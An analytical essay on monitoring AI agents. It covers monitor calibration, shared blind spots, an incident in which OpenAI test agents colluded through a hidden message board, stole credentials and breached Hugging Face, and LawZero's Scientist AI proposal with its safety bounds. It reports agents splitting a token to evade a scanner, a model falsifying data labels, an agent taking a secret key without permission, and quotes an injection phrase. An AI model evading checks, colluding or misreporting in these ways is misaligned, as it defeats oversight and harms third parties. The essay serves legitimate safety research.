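Checking a monitor's calibration on rare harms takes a lot of data. Suppose a monitor assigns each of 100,000 actions a one in 10,000 risk of causing harm, and investigators later find that ten of them did, as predicted. With ten events, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5 to 18 in 100,000, so the monitor's estimate could still be wrong by about a factor of two in either direction. For actions with a risk of one in a million, an equally precise test would need ten million cases, and investigators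 would have to establish the outcome of every one.

There may be no real cases of the most severe harms. OpenAI reserves grade 4 for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. According to the system card, its monitor has given this grade only by mistake or in artificial tests. OpenAI can use these tests to check that the monitor recognises such a plan, but it has no record of real plans to check a probability against.

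Artificial tests can also make a monitor's alarms look far more reliable than they would be in deployment. If half the cases in a test are harmful, an alarm from the monitor in the base-rate example would be right 99.5% of the time. In deployment, where one action in 10,000 is harmful, the same alarm would be right less than 2% of the time. Developers can correct for this if they know how common harm is in deployment, but they don't know this for a new kind of catastrophe.

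The best available test is probably to check a monitor's calibration on smaller, more common harms, such as minor data leaks, and hope that it carries over to severe ones. This test would catch a monitor that is generally overconfident, but it could miss one that is accurate about careless agents and wrong about agents that plan ahead.

### Does the monitor have to match the agent's ability?

Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it judges. In computer security, for example, a monitor may read an agent's commands and fail to detect anything wrong if it doesn't understand the software flaw the agent has found. Astra and Sol already differ greatly in their hacking ability. In one OpenAI test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 software targets and Sol into one.

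On the other hand, recognising a harmful action is often easier than thinking of it. The monitor can also read the agent's reasoning and the results of its commands, which gives it an advantage over an outside observer. In OpenAI's main monitorability tests, Sol judged Astra, in effect a weaker monitor watching a stronger agent. The tests show that such a monitor can be useful, but they used only one monitor model, so they don't show how much a stronger one would add.

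OpenAI's analysis of the mistakes is more informative. In some cases, the monitor misunderstood what had happened. In a test about asking permission, it lost track of whether the user had approved an action before or after the agent took it. In the coding tests, it raised false alarms when Sol tried a suspicious shortcut and then undid it. A more capable monitor would probably make fewer mistakes like these.

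A monitor's ability helps less when the record lacks the necessary information. The first layer of the production system caught almost no deliberately wrong answers from Astra and did no better with Sol, so the gap in ability between monitor and agent can't be the main explanation. A single wrong answer is weak evidence about why an agent gave it. A better monitor might compare the answer with the agent's results on similar questions, but it would need access to them.

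A monitor may also be unable to tell whether an action was permitted. In one case that OpenAI's monitor flagged, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Nothing in the conversation gave it permission to take the key. If the user had given permission in an earlier meeting, the same action would have been harmless, but no monitor, however intelligent, could have learned that from the record.

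Parity with the agent is therefore a reasonable requirement for a monitor that has to recognise sophisticated attacks, but it is not sufficient. It is also not always necessary, because weaker monitors can catch the crude misbehaviour found in most published cases.

### Does the monitor make the same mistakes as the agent?

Extra monitors help only to the extent that they catch harmful actions the others miss. If two monitors each miss 5% of harmful actions, both miss only 0.25% when their mistakes are independent, but the full 5% when they miss exactly the same actions.

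A monitor can also miss an agent's mistakes, even when neither system has a hidden goal. For example, an agent might install a dangerous software library because its training data described the library as safe. A monitor that learned from the same data would probably approve the installation.

A monitor might also be lenient, recognising a harmful action but letting it pass because the agent is a copy of the same model or resembles it. The summary of Wiblin's interview mentions "peer-preservation", in which AI models act to protect other AI systems from shutdown, and Bengio thinks models can learn such behaviour from human text. Wiblin thought the most likely outcome was that companies would automate AI research, have the AI monitor itself, and be reassured when it flagged nothing.

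We can't tell from OpenAI's published results how serious this is, because the monitors and agents both come from OpenAI. GPT-5.4 monitors the internal coding agents, and Sol monitored Astra in the main monitorability tests. A proper measurement would use agents and monitors from several developers. Every monitor would judge the same records, and people would establish which actions were really harmful. If monitors missed more of the harm done by their own developer's agents than monitors from other developers did, that would be evidence of shared blind spots or leniency. Changing only the agent's name in the records would help separate the two.

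Indirect evidence suggests that a language model can be unreliable in this kind of job. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI's system card, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. A monitor also labels data, and OpenAI used Sol as the monitor in its main tests. The task was unusual and didn't involve judging another agent's behaviour, so the results don't show that Sol mislabels records when it monitors agents. But they give companies a reason not to assume that a model will label data honestly just because labelling is its only task.

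### Harm spread over many actions

An agent can cause harm through a sequence of steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case involving a model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long periods. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a kind of password, in its command. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner. The model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

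The scanner failed because it checked each command separately for a forbidden string. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would easily have caught this case. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

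OpenAI tested the new system by replaying a small set of situations where the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replays. The cases also came from failures OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the first weeks after it restored access. However, it describes the initial version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and says it has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

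Longer records also make the monitor's task harder, because it has to remember an instruction from hours earlier and detect when a later command conflicts with it. OpenAI found that its agents became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. A monitor made from a similar language model could have the same weakness.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws, and they were apparently looking for solutions to the test. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that about 1,200 agents cooperated through a secret message board, and that 700 of them worked on the attack.

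The incident is useful evidence about monitoring because alarms went off well before the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI gives the following sequence:

- On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using a software package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
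- On 5 July, another alert followed a failure of the server. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access, took the server offline and blocked the methods the agents had used. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents found another way to leave messages and reached the public internet. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
- On 19 July, the cybersecurity tool detected unusual activity again. OpenAI stopped the tests after investigating, and on 20 July it connected its agents with the attack.

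The alerts in June and early July were real, and people investigated them. The failure came afterwards, when staff judged that the tests could continue and the managers responsible for incidents did not understand what the message board meant. A better detector alone would not have fixed this. A monitor also needs a rule for what happens after an alarm, and someone with the authority and time to apply it.

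The monitoring also had limited coverage. OpenAI ran the tests without its usual production safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and its chain-of-thought monitoring had concentrated on internal coding work, not research. The reassuring record from March therefore provides no evidence about the setting where the most serious known incident occurred.

The attack also showed a limit of judging one agent's session at a time. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' access credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board for other agents to use. Agents in separate tests later copied each other's methods and used credentials that other agents had stolen. A monitor reading a single session might see an agent obtain a credential without seeing where it came from or how many other agents were using it. A monitor would have to connect the sessions to judge the whole attack.

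OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have detected the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, a separate system that reviews risky commands before they run flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt OpenAI tested. Both claims are plausible because the agents' actions were flagrant. But OpenAI made them about its own systems after learning what had happened, and it gave no false-alarm rate for either. The page would have helped only if the security team had responded more firmly than the staff on call did in June.

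METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, independently investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their work is a valuable check on the account of the attack, but it was not meant to test whether the new monitor would have stopped it.

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials from the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool's data. Every estimate of a monitor's accuracy depends on the agent being unable to do this, so developers have to protect the monitor as well as test it.

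### Delay and cost

The internal monitor that OpenAI described in March grades each session within 30 minutes of its end, according to AI News. That is soon enough to learn from mistakes or catch an agent working slowly towards something harmful, but too late to stop a harmful command from running, so the monitor can't serve as a guardrail.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A pause could therefore come an hour after the discovery.

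During the attack, agents controlled Hugging Face's servers through a program that checked for new commands every five seconds. But they took almost 13 hours to get from running code in a single server process to having administrator access across several systems. A monitor with an hour's delay would have been too slow to prevent the initial break-in, but fast enough to prevent much of what followed.

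A guardrail avoids the delay by checking each action before the agent takes it, but then the agent has to wait. OpenAI's command-review system reduces the waiting by checking only commands that require elevated permissions, so it misses harm that an agent can do with ordinary permissions.

Checking every action against the whole history can also take a lot of compute. In a session of 1,000 equally long steps, a monitor that reads the record once at the end reads 1,000 steps. One that rereads the full record before every step reads 1 + 2 + … + 1,000, or 500,500 steps. Engineers can avoid much of this rereading by storing earlier results, but a monitor as large as the agent would still add considerable compute.

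OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use outside the company comes at a "significant compute cost". The company has also promised to put significantly more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in remarks reproduced by the newsletter thezvi that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to its new monitoring systems. These statements show that at least one leading company will pay for extensive monitoring after a serious incident. They don't give the cost per task, which a smaller company would need to know.

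### What would a predictor without goals improve?

A predictor without goals would help most in reducing leniency and deception. It would have no reason to protect another AI system or to please the people reading its verdict. If training did produce such a predictor, a company could rule out the possibility that a low risk estimate came from a monitor that detected the danger and concealed it.

An honest monitor would still make mistakes. The summary of Wiblin's interview says that Scientist AI could learn from mostly the same data as today's language models, so it could share some of their factual errors. Bengio also suggests using the same model as both agent and guardrail, with different questions for each role. Because the two would train together, he argues, the agent would not learn to get past the guardrail as a separately trained opponent might. But any factual error in the model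 could then affect both the agent's proposed actions and the guardrail's check of them.

Calibration could improve too, but removing goals would not be enough, since a weather model has no goals and can still be badly calibrated. The improvement would have to come from how Bengio and colleagues plan to train the predictor, which includes training it to estimate how likely its own answers are to be correct. In the base-rate example, a well-calibrated predictor would give an average probability of about 2% to the actions that the classifier flags, and users could decide whether that probability was high enough to block them. For harms that have never happened, however, the estimate would depend on the predictor's theories, and nobody could check it against a record of outcomes.

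The other requirements are largely separate from whether a monitor has goals. A predictor can't read reasoning that an agent never wrote, though a well-calibrated predictor should report its uncertainty about whether the agent is sandbagging. It would need to be capable enough to understand a sophisticated attack, and it would need access to the whole session or to many sessions at once. Producing explanations as well as probabilities might make it slower and more expensive than a classifier. Its developers would still have to decide which systems it covers, how to protect it from the agents, and who must act on an alarm.

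## Why train a new predictor when existing models can be fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning an existing language model is the quickest way to make a better monitor, and the result might be good enough. The argument for training a new predictor is that existing models may have unwanted goals that fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to remove.

Bengio and colleagues suspect that both pretraining and fine-tuning can teach a model unwanted behavior. Models are pretrained on human text, which is full of people who protect themselves, deceive rivals and side with friends. They are then fine-tuned using ratings from people, who can score a flattering answer above an accurate one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the results could range from harmless-seeming flattery to deception and resistance to shutdown.

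Some experimental evidence suggests that imitation can change more than a model's style. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that six small open models shifted towards the belief behind the reactions by about 14 to 23 points, on kinds of test item not covered in training. Excluding the test situations most similar to the training ones barely changed the shift. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a related finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text that mentions undesirable behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way.

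Beliefs differ from goals, and neither finding shows that ordinary pretraining produces a dangerous goal. But if imitation can leave general tendencies in a model, a developer who fine-tunes it has to consider which of them remain. Fine-tuning mainly corrects the kinds of answers that the new data cover. For example, if a model tends to be lenient towards copies of itself, fine-tuning it as a monitor on 100,000 records of careless agents might not reveal or correct that leniency.

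### What fine-tuning keeps and loses

A fine-tuned monitor starts with the original model's knowledge of software, people and how plans go wrong. Another company has already paid to train that model, so the monitor's developer pays only for the fine-tuning. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, training a Scientist AI from scratch at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars. That is far more than the C$300 million that Canada and Germany have committed to LawZero, as reported in BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

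If LawZero trained a predictor from scratch, it could still use existing kinds of neural network and optimisation methods. It would mainly change the data format and the training objective.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that the new format keeps all the information a language model uses. One could ask the predictor how likely each possible word is to come next in an unfinished text, and so recover what an ordinary language model would output. In principle, then, the new predictor could be as capable as a language model trained on the same data with the same amount of computing. They acknowledge that they have not tested whether current training methods can achieve this.

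Bengio says fine-tuning loses the mathematical guarantees. They apply to a predictor that has learned only from relabelled data, whereas an existing model has already learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. The safety theorem also relies on dangerous predictors being very rare among the networks from which training starts. This is plausible for random networks, but a pretrained model's earlier training may have made a dangerous result more likely.

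Losing the guarantees matters only if they would hold for a real predictor trained from scratch, and nobody has tested the assumptions behind them. Until someone tests them, a company could reasonably prefer a fine-tuned monitor with a good record to a new predictor supported only by a theoretical argument.

### Separating claims from facts

The Scientist AI method begins by relabelling the training data, a step that Bengio and colleagues call contextualisation. Each record becomes one of two kinds:

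- A **factual observation** records a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement.
- A **communication act** records that a named source said something, with details such as where and when.

Suppose a web page says that a software library is safe. The relabelled dataset would contain something like "this page stated in March 2026 that the library is safe", rather than "the library is safe" as a fact. The relabelled statement is true whether or not the library is safe.

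Most ordinary text becomes communication acts, even text that makes no factual claim. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is either true or false. Bengio and colleagues treat moral claims the same way, so the designers don't have to decide which moral views are correct. They also don't promise that the predictor will discover the moral truth.

The plain form, "the library is safe", can still express hypotheses that nobody has confirmed. A guardrail uses this form to check whether a patch will leak customer data, because its purpose is to predict what will happen, not what people would say about it.

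The distinction could be useful in a monitor. If an agent writes "the security team approved this command", the predictor receives this as a claim by the agent, and its predictions can account for the agent's possible reasons for writing it. The predictor likewise treats an instruction hidden in a document, such as "ignore all previous instructions", only as evidence that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection against such attacks, but note that an attacker could still target the relabelling system or systematically corrupt the training data.

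The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished algorithm, and the line between facts and communication acts is not always clear. The paper classifies scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts, but it uses "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a fact. LawZero also counts "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement. The ideal posterior treats every factual observation as certain, so if a false claim enters the dataset as a fact, later evidence cannot correct it.

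Bengio and colleagues reduce this risk by treating a record as a communication act unless it clearly qualifies as a fact. But a dataset for a frontier model would be far too large to label by hand, so developers would probably use a language model, and its errors and biases could carry over to the new predictor.

### Explaining the data instead of imitating it

The relabelled data rarely say whether a claim is true, so the predictor has to infer it. Bengio and colleagues treat the truth of each claim as a latent variable, meaning something that nobody has observed directly but that helps to explain what they have observed. Training works roughly like this:

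1. The predictor receives a record, such as a web page's claim that a library is safe.
2. Another trained model, called the Explainer, proposes a few statements that might explain the record. It must include "the library is safe", and it can add others, such as "the page copied the developer's announcement".
3. The predictor estimates how likely each of these statements is to be true.
4. The training process adjusts the predictor so that its probabilities are consistent with one another and account for the data.

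The probability of "the library is safe" rises or falls with how well the statement explains many records together, including reviews, bug reports and test results, and no step compares the statement with a known answer.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a web page where the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s². This would explain why a dropped cup hits the floor, but it conflicts with many other observations, such as gravity being slightly weaker at the equator than at the poles. The predictor should therefore give the claim a probability close to zero and explain the page another way, for example by the society's mistaken beliefs.

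Once trained, the predictor can answer a question directly or, more slowly, with the Explainer's help. The Explainer proposes several sets of relevant statements. The predictor estimates how likely they are and what the answer would be if they were true or false, and the system averages the results. Bengio and colleagues compare this to judging a mathematical conjecture with a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence than a first impression. The system can also show the user the statements it considered so people can check its reasoning.

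### Twenty pages that repeat a false claim

Suppose twenty web pages describe a software library as safe, but someone has run a test in which the library sent a password to an unknown server. The pages enter the dataset as communication acts and the test result as a factual observation. A coding agent now proposes to install the library.

The Explainer proposes two statements, "the library is safe" and "all the pages copied the developer's announcement". Each can be true or false, which gives four possible explanations. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each explanation starts with a probability of 25%. A page written independently has an 80% chance of calling the library safe if it is safe and a 40% chance if it is not. The same chances apply to the developer's announcement, which the other pages may have copied. The test has a 1% chance of giving this result if the library is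 safe and a 50% chance if it is not.

| Explanation | Chance that all twenty pages say "safe" | Chance of the test result | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe library, independent pages | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.06% |
| Unsafe library, independent pages | 0.00000001 | 0.5 | Almost zero |
| Safe library, copied pages | 0.8 | 0.01 | 3.8% |
| Unsafe library, copied pages | 0.4 | 0.5 | 96.1% |

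Adding the two rows in which the library is safe gives a probability of about 3.9%. If someone instead asked the predictor whether the next page to copy the announcement would call the library safe, it should be almost certain that it would. A model that only imitates web pages learns to answer this second question, whereas the new training method is meant to let people ask whether the library is actually safe.

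Without the test result, the same calculation gives a 67% chance that the library is safe, so relabelling the pages isn't enough to reveal the truth. It does stop twenty copies of one announcement from counting as twenty independent reports. If a false belief is widespread and no measurement contradicts it, the predictor can at best report its uncertainty.

The answer also depends heavily on what the Explainer proposes. If it never suggested that the pages were copies, and the predictor treated them as independent, the estimated chance that the library is safe would be 99.995%, even with the test result. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not an independent source of truth, but in this example one missing hypothesis would reverse the guardrail's decision. They require the Explainer to propose that the claim is true, but it has to learn from training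 which other explanations to consider.

### When should the predictor admit that it doesn't know?

A real predictor can only approximate the posterior, so some of its answers will be wrong even by the standard of its own data and assumptions. Bengio and colleagues are especially concerned about confident mistakes. In one version of their test, the predictor fails if it gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%.

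They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the predictor's answers approach the posterior on the questions people ask. This assumption would have to be tested experimentally. Even if it holds, the predictor could be overconfident about unusual questions, because the result only limits how often it fails.

A guardrail can allow for these errors by leaving a margin. Suppose the harm threshold is 3%, and the predictor's estimates are nearly always within one percentage point of the posterior. The guardrail should then approve an action only if its estimated risk is below 2%. The shop's patch, with an average risk of about 2.3%, would pass the 3% threshold but not the 2% one, so the system would have to treat the answer as unknown and take its fallback action. Bengio and colleagues leave the task of finding out how large the errors are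 to future work.

### Does "X is true" really mean that X is true?

When asked whether X is true, the predictor might learn to answer with what a well-informed person would say about X. Most training data could not reveal this, because well-informed people are usually right. The two would differ when people are fooled, such as by a patch with a back door that no human reviewer would notice, and a guardrail would be most valuable in these cases.

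This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, which Christiano and colleagues described in 2021. The problem is how to make a model's answers reflect what it has learned, when training can only check answers that people can verify. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explains that developers normally have to show a model examples of anything they want to ask it about. If nobody has observed the underlying cause of an event, they have no examples of it to show.

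He proposes to solve this by having the model express hidden causes in natural language. The predictor learns what words mean from its training records and can then apply them to things nobody has observed. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues add that a statement has to make sense across paraphrases, translations, measurements and logical consequences. A hidden meaning for "the library is safe" would usually fit the evidence less well or need a more complicated explanation. The Explainer also has to give reasons, and training penalises those that do not support the conclusion.

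This is a good argument against meanings that are arbitrary or inconsistent. It is less convincing against "what a well-informed person would say", because informed opinion is also fairly consistent across paraphrases and translations, and explains very well what people write. Bengio and colleagues reply that facts usually cause people's beliefs, so a single fact can explain what many people say in many contexts. That is true of most beliefs, but it doesn't help when many people share a mistake.

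Measurements that contradict popular opinion probably help more, because a predictor that reports opinion will get them wrong. But the paper acknowledges that nobody can directly observe an agent's intentions, thoughts or beliefs. A monitor may need to judge these, for example to decide whether an agent gave a wrong answer on purpose. The predictor would have to apply what it learned about truth in measurable areas to questions whose answers nobody can measure.

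The predictor might also contain information that it cannot put into words. Experienced engineers sometimes sense that a piece of code is wrong before they can say why. Similarly, a neural network could contain a pattern that distinguishes dangerous patches but matches no sentence the Explainer could propose. Bengio and colleagues concede that this limitation means their design only partly solves the ELK problem. They argue that their safety guarantees don't need a full solution, because a predictor would be dangerous only if it gave misleading risk estimates in a coordinated way, and they expect training to produce such a predictor very rarely.

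Fine-tuning may make the problem harder. An existing language model is already very good at predicting what people would say, so the easiest way for it to learn the new task could be to reuse that ability. A model trained from scratch wouldn't start with that ability, but it could still learn it, since the new dataset would contain far more human claims than measurements.

### LawZero's experiments

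LawZero's early plan was to demonstrate its method on open-source models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a frontier-scale version, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. By the Wiblin interview in April 2026, LawZero had two experimental tracks. In one, researchers train small models from scratch with the Scientist AI objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they fine-tune existing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to behave more like a Scientist AI.

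LawZero appears to have published no results from either track by late 2026, including model sizes, comparisons or accuracy figures. The 2026 theory paper contains no experiments. LawZero has published work on whether language models can recognise random disturbances in their internal activity, but this work addresses whether a model could tell that it is in training and does not test the new method. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

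The theory paper does propose several tests of whether a predictor understands the difference between claims and facts:

- **Matched questions.** Researchers ask about "the library is safe" and "the developer said the library is safe". The answers should differ when the developer has a reason to lie.
- **Rewording.** The probability should stay the same when researchers paraphrase or translate a statement.
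- **Logic.** A leak of customers' addresses cannot be more likely than a leak of any customer data, because the first is a case of the second.
- **Unfamiliar subjects.** Researchers ask for the truth of statements in areas where the training data contain mostly claims and few measurements.
- **The Explainer's proposals.** Researchers check whether it explains the data with facts about the world or only with facts about who said what.

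A predictor that reported informed opinion could still pass the rewording and logic tests. The test on unfamiliar subjects would be more revealing if researchers chose questions where most people are wrong and kept the correct measurements out of the training data. A predictor would then fail if it confidently gave the popular answer.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest a test of their safety argument. Researchers would train predictors from many random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but the test could not prove that claim even if it found none.

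A model trained from scratch differs from an ordinary one in both data format and objective, so researchers would have to change each separately to find out which one helps. In the fine-tuning track, they would need a control model that receives the same amount of extra training on the same text without the new labels. Otherwise, any improvement in honesty might come from the extra training alone.

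Small models also limit what the experiments can show. The experiments could test whether the new method improves calibration, but small models may be incapable of sustained deception under either training method. In that case, finding no deception in the new predictor would be little evidence that the method prevents it.

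## Does the argument that the predictor has no goals of its own hold?

We have good reason to expect fewer hidden goals in Bengio and colleagues' predictor than in today's models, because nothing in its training rewards it for its effects on the world. But they haven't shown that the remaining chance of a dangerous predictor is small. That chance depends on two quantities that nobody can yet measure.

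Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Scientist AI* that a network could acquire goals partway through training. Training starts from a random network, which has no coherent goals, and aims at the posterior, which has none either, because it follows mechanically from the prior assumptions and the data. But real training stops short of the posterior, so it could leave the network with goals acquired along the way.

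### Training without a reward for consequences

A footballer on Brazil's team could predict a World Cup match accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. LawZero uses this example to show how rewarding a predictor for accuracy can give it a reason to make its predictions come true. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that reason.

Stated informally, the rule is that no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether those effects have happened or are only expected or wanted. Reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes breaks this rule, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor's training uses no reinforcement learning. A company could also break the rule less obviously by deploying five versions of a predictor for a month and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, because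 it would be selecting partly for the ability to make forecasts come true.

The predictor can still learn about consequences. It can answer "What would happen if the system released this answer?" because it is trained to match the posterior, regardless of whether the outcome is good or bad. Developers may also record what happens after deployment, but only as data for a later training run.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, which involves relabelling the possible futures while leaving the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, for example by swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if an update from one predictor to another is always exactly as likely as the update between their relabelled counterparts. A developer who rewarded predictors for bringing about heads would break this condition, because the swap would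 turn the reward into one for tails. The posterior stays the same under every such relabelling.

The formal condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and exactly how it relates to the informal rule is still an open question. One proposed method first trains the predictor's beliefs about the past, then trains its forecasts from those beliefs, and blocks forecast errors from changing the beliefs. Bengio and colleagues have not yet established whether this method meets the formal condition.

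### A random walk that follows its own forecast

The main example is a marker that moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor announces the probability that the marker will move right. Any announced probability between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, and a predictor could steer the marker by choosing among them.

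Left and right are mirror images in this world, so a consequence-invariant predictor has to treat them alike. If it outputs a 70% chance of a step right at position −3, it must output a 30% chance of a step right at position 3. It therefore can't steer the marker to position 5, because it would have to push the marker right from every position below 5, including −3 and 3.

The symmetry doesn't prevent the predictor from steering the marker towards zero. A predictor that gives 70% at −3 and 30% at 3 satisfies the mirror condition, yet it pushes the marker towards zero from both sides. In a second version of the example, the line closes into a circle and the marker starts at a random point. All positions are then equivalent, so the predictor can't favour one.

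The protection therefore depends on how symmetrical the world is. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. Many real harms may resemble the unprotected case. For example, a future in which a company keeps its predictor running has different causes and a different prior probability from one in which it shuts the predictor down, so a relabelling that swaps the two is probably not allowed.

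The predictor in the example is also invariant. Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the training process, because a random network starts with lopsided errors. Even training that favours neither side can, by accident, produce a predictor that favours one. Their main theorem is about how often such an accident would be dangerous.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the risk of a chosen harm by more than the overall limit for the deployment. Theorem 5.26 limits the chance that training has produced such a predictor at any given step:

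chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms depend on sorting predictors into narrow bands by their loss, a number that measures how far a predictor is from the posterior.

- **R_shell** describes random networks before training. Some fraction of the random networks in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions.
- **C_bad** describes training. It is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within any band.

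In every band, the fraction of random networks that are dangerous is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that fraction by at most C_bad, so the dangerous fraction of trained networks in the band is at most C_bad × R_shell. Every trained network falls into some band, so the same limit holds for trained networks overall.

For example, suppose that one random network in a million is dangerous in the worst band, and that training multiplies the dangerous fraction by at most 100. Then at most one training run in 10,000 produces a dangerous predictor.

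The proof is correct, but it is only algebra after assuming that C_bad exists. That assumption is weaker than it may seem, because C_bad only has to be finite. If it were a million in this example, the limit on the chance would be 1, which rules out nothing. The safety case therefore depends on the further claim that the product is small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't directly compute either quantity in practice.

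### Ten thousand coordinated mistakes

The argument for a small R_shell is that some harms require many mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental health chatbot. To severely harm 100 initially healthy users, the chatbot would have to influence each one gradually, and the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 crucial replies per user. That makes 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

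They warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because a single flaw can cause many mistakes. Suppose one predictor in 10,000 can't recognise slow emotional manipulation. It would make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, so the dangerous fraction would be about one in 10,000. That predictor would count as dangerous because of its blind spot, even though it had no goal.

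Bengio and colleagues agree that a systematic misunderstanding of this kind would be dangerous. They expect it to be rare because it would usually conflict with other evidence in the training data, though a subtle misunderstanding that appears in much of the data is less likely to conflict with the rest.

An appendix to the paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. A predictor's errors can be represented as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question, where arrows in the same band have roughly the same length. If only 10 of 1,000 dimensions matter for a particular harm, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, those 10 dimensions contain 1% of the squared error on average. The chance that they contain at least half of it is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

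A real network is unlikely to make errors equally in every direction, because the same weights produce all its answers. If its errors could vary in only 20 independent ways, and ten of those mattered for the harm, those ten would account for half of the squared error on average. By the appendix's own account, harmful errors can stop being rare if they line up with changes that barely affect the loss.

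The appendix then combines four terms into a limit on the dangerous fraction of trained networks in a band:

dangerous fraction ≤ exp(training + initialisation + patterns − rarity)

- **Training** measures how strongly danger is correlated with features that influence training.
- **Initialisation** measures how far real random networks depart from an even spread.
- **Patterns** is the logarithm of the number of different error patterns that could cause the harm.
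- **Rarity** measures how uncommon each pattern is under an even spread.

The limit is useful only if the rarity term is much larger than the other three together. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be, because they think rarity grows with the enormous number of possible questions, while the training and pattern terms grow only with the number of coordinated errors. They also point out that random networks can start with risk estimates near 50%, far above the very low estimates that would lead a guardrail to wrongly approve an action. That helps before training, but an accurate predictor has to give low risk estimates most of the time, because most actions are harmless.

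In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio made a similar calculation for the board game Go. A player who moves at random has perhaps a 1% chance of finding a good move each time, so the chance of finding 100 in a row is 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet developers have trained programs to win at Go by rewarding wins. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and the research programme depends on training to find one. So the rarity of a dangerous network protects us only if training doesn't favour it.

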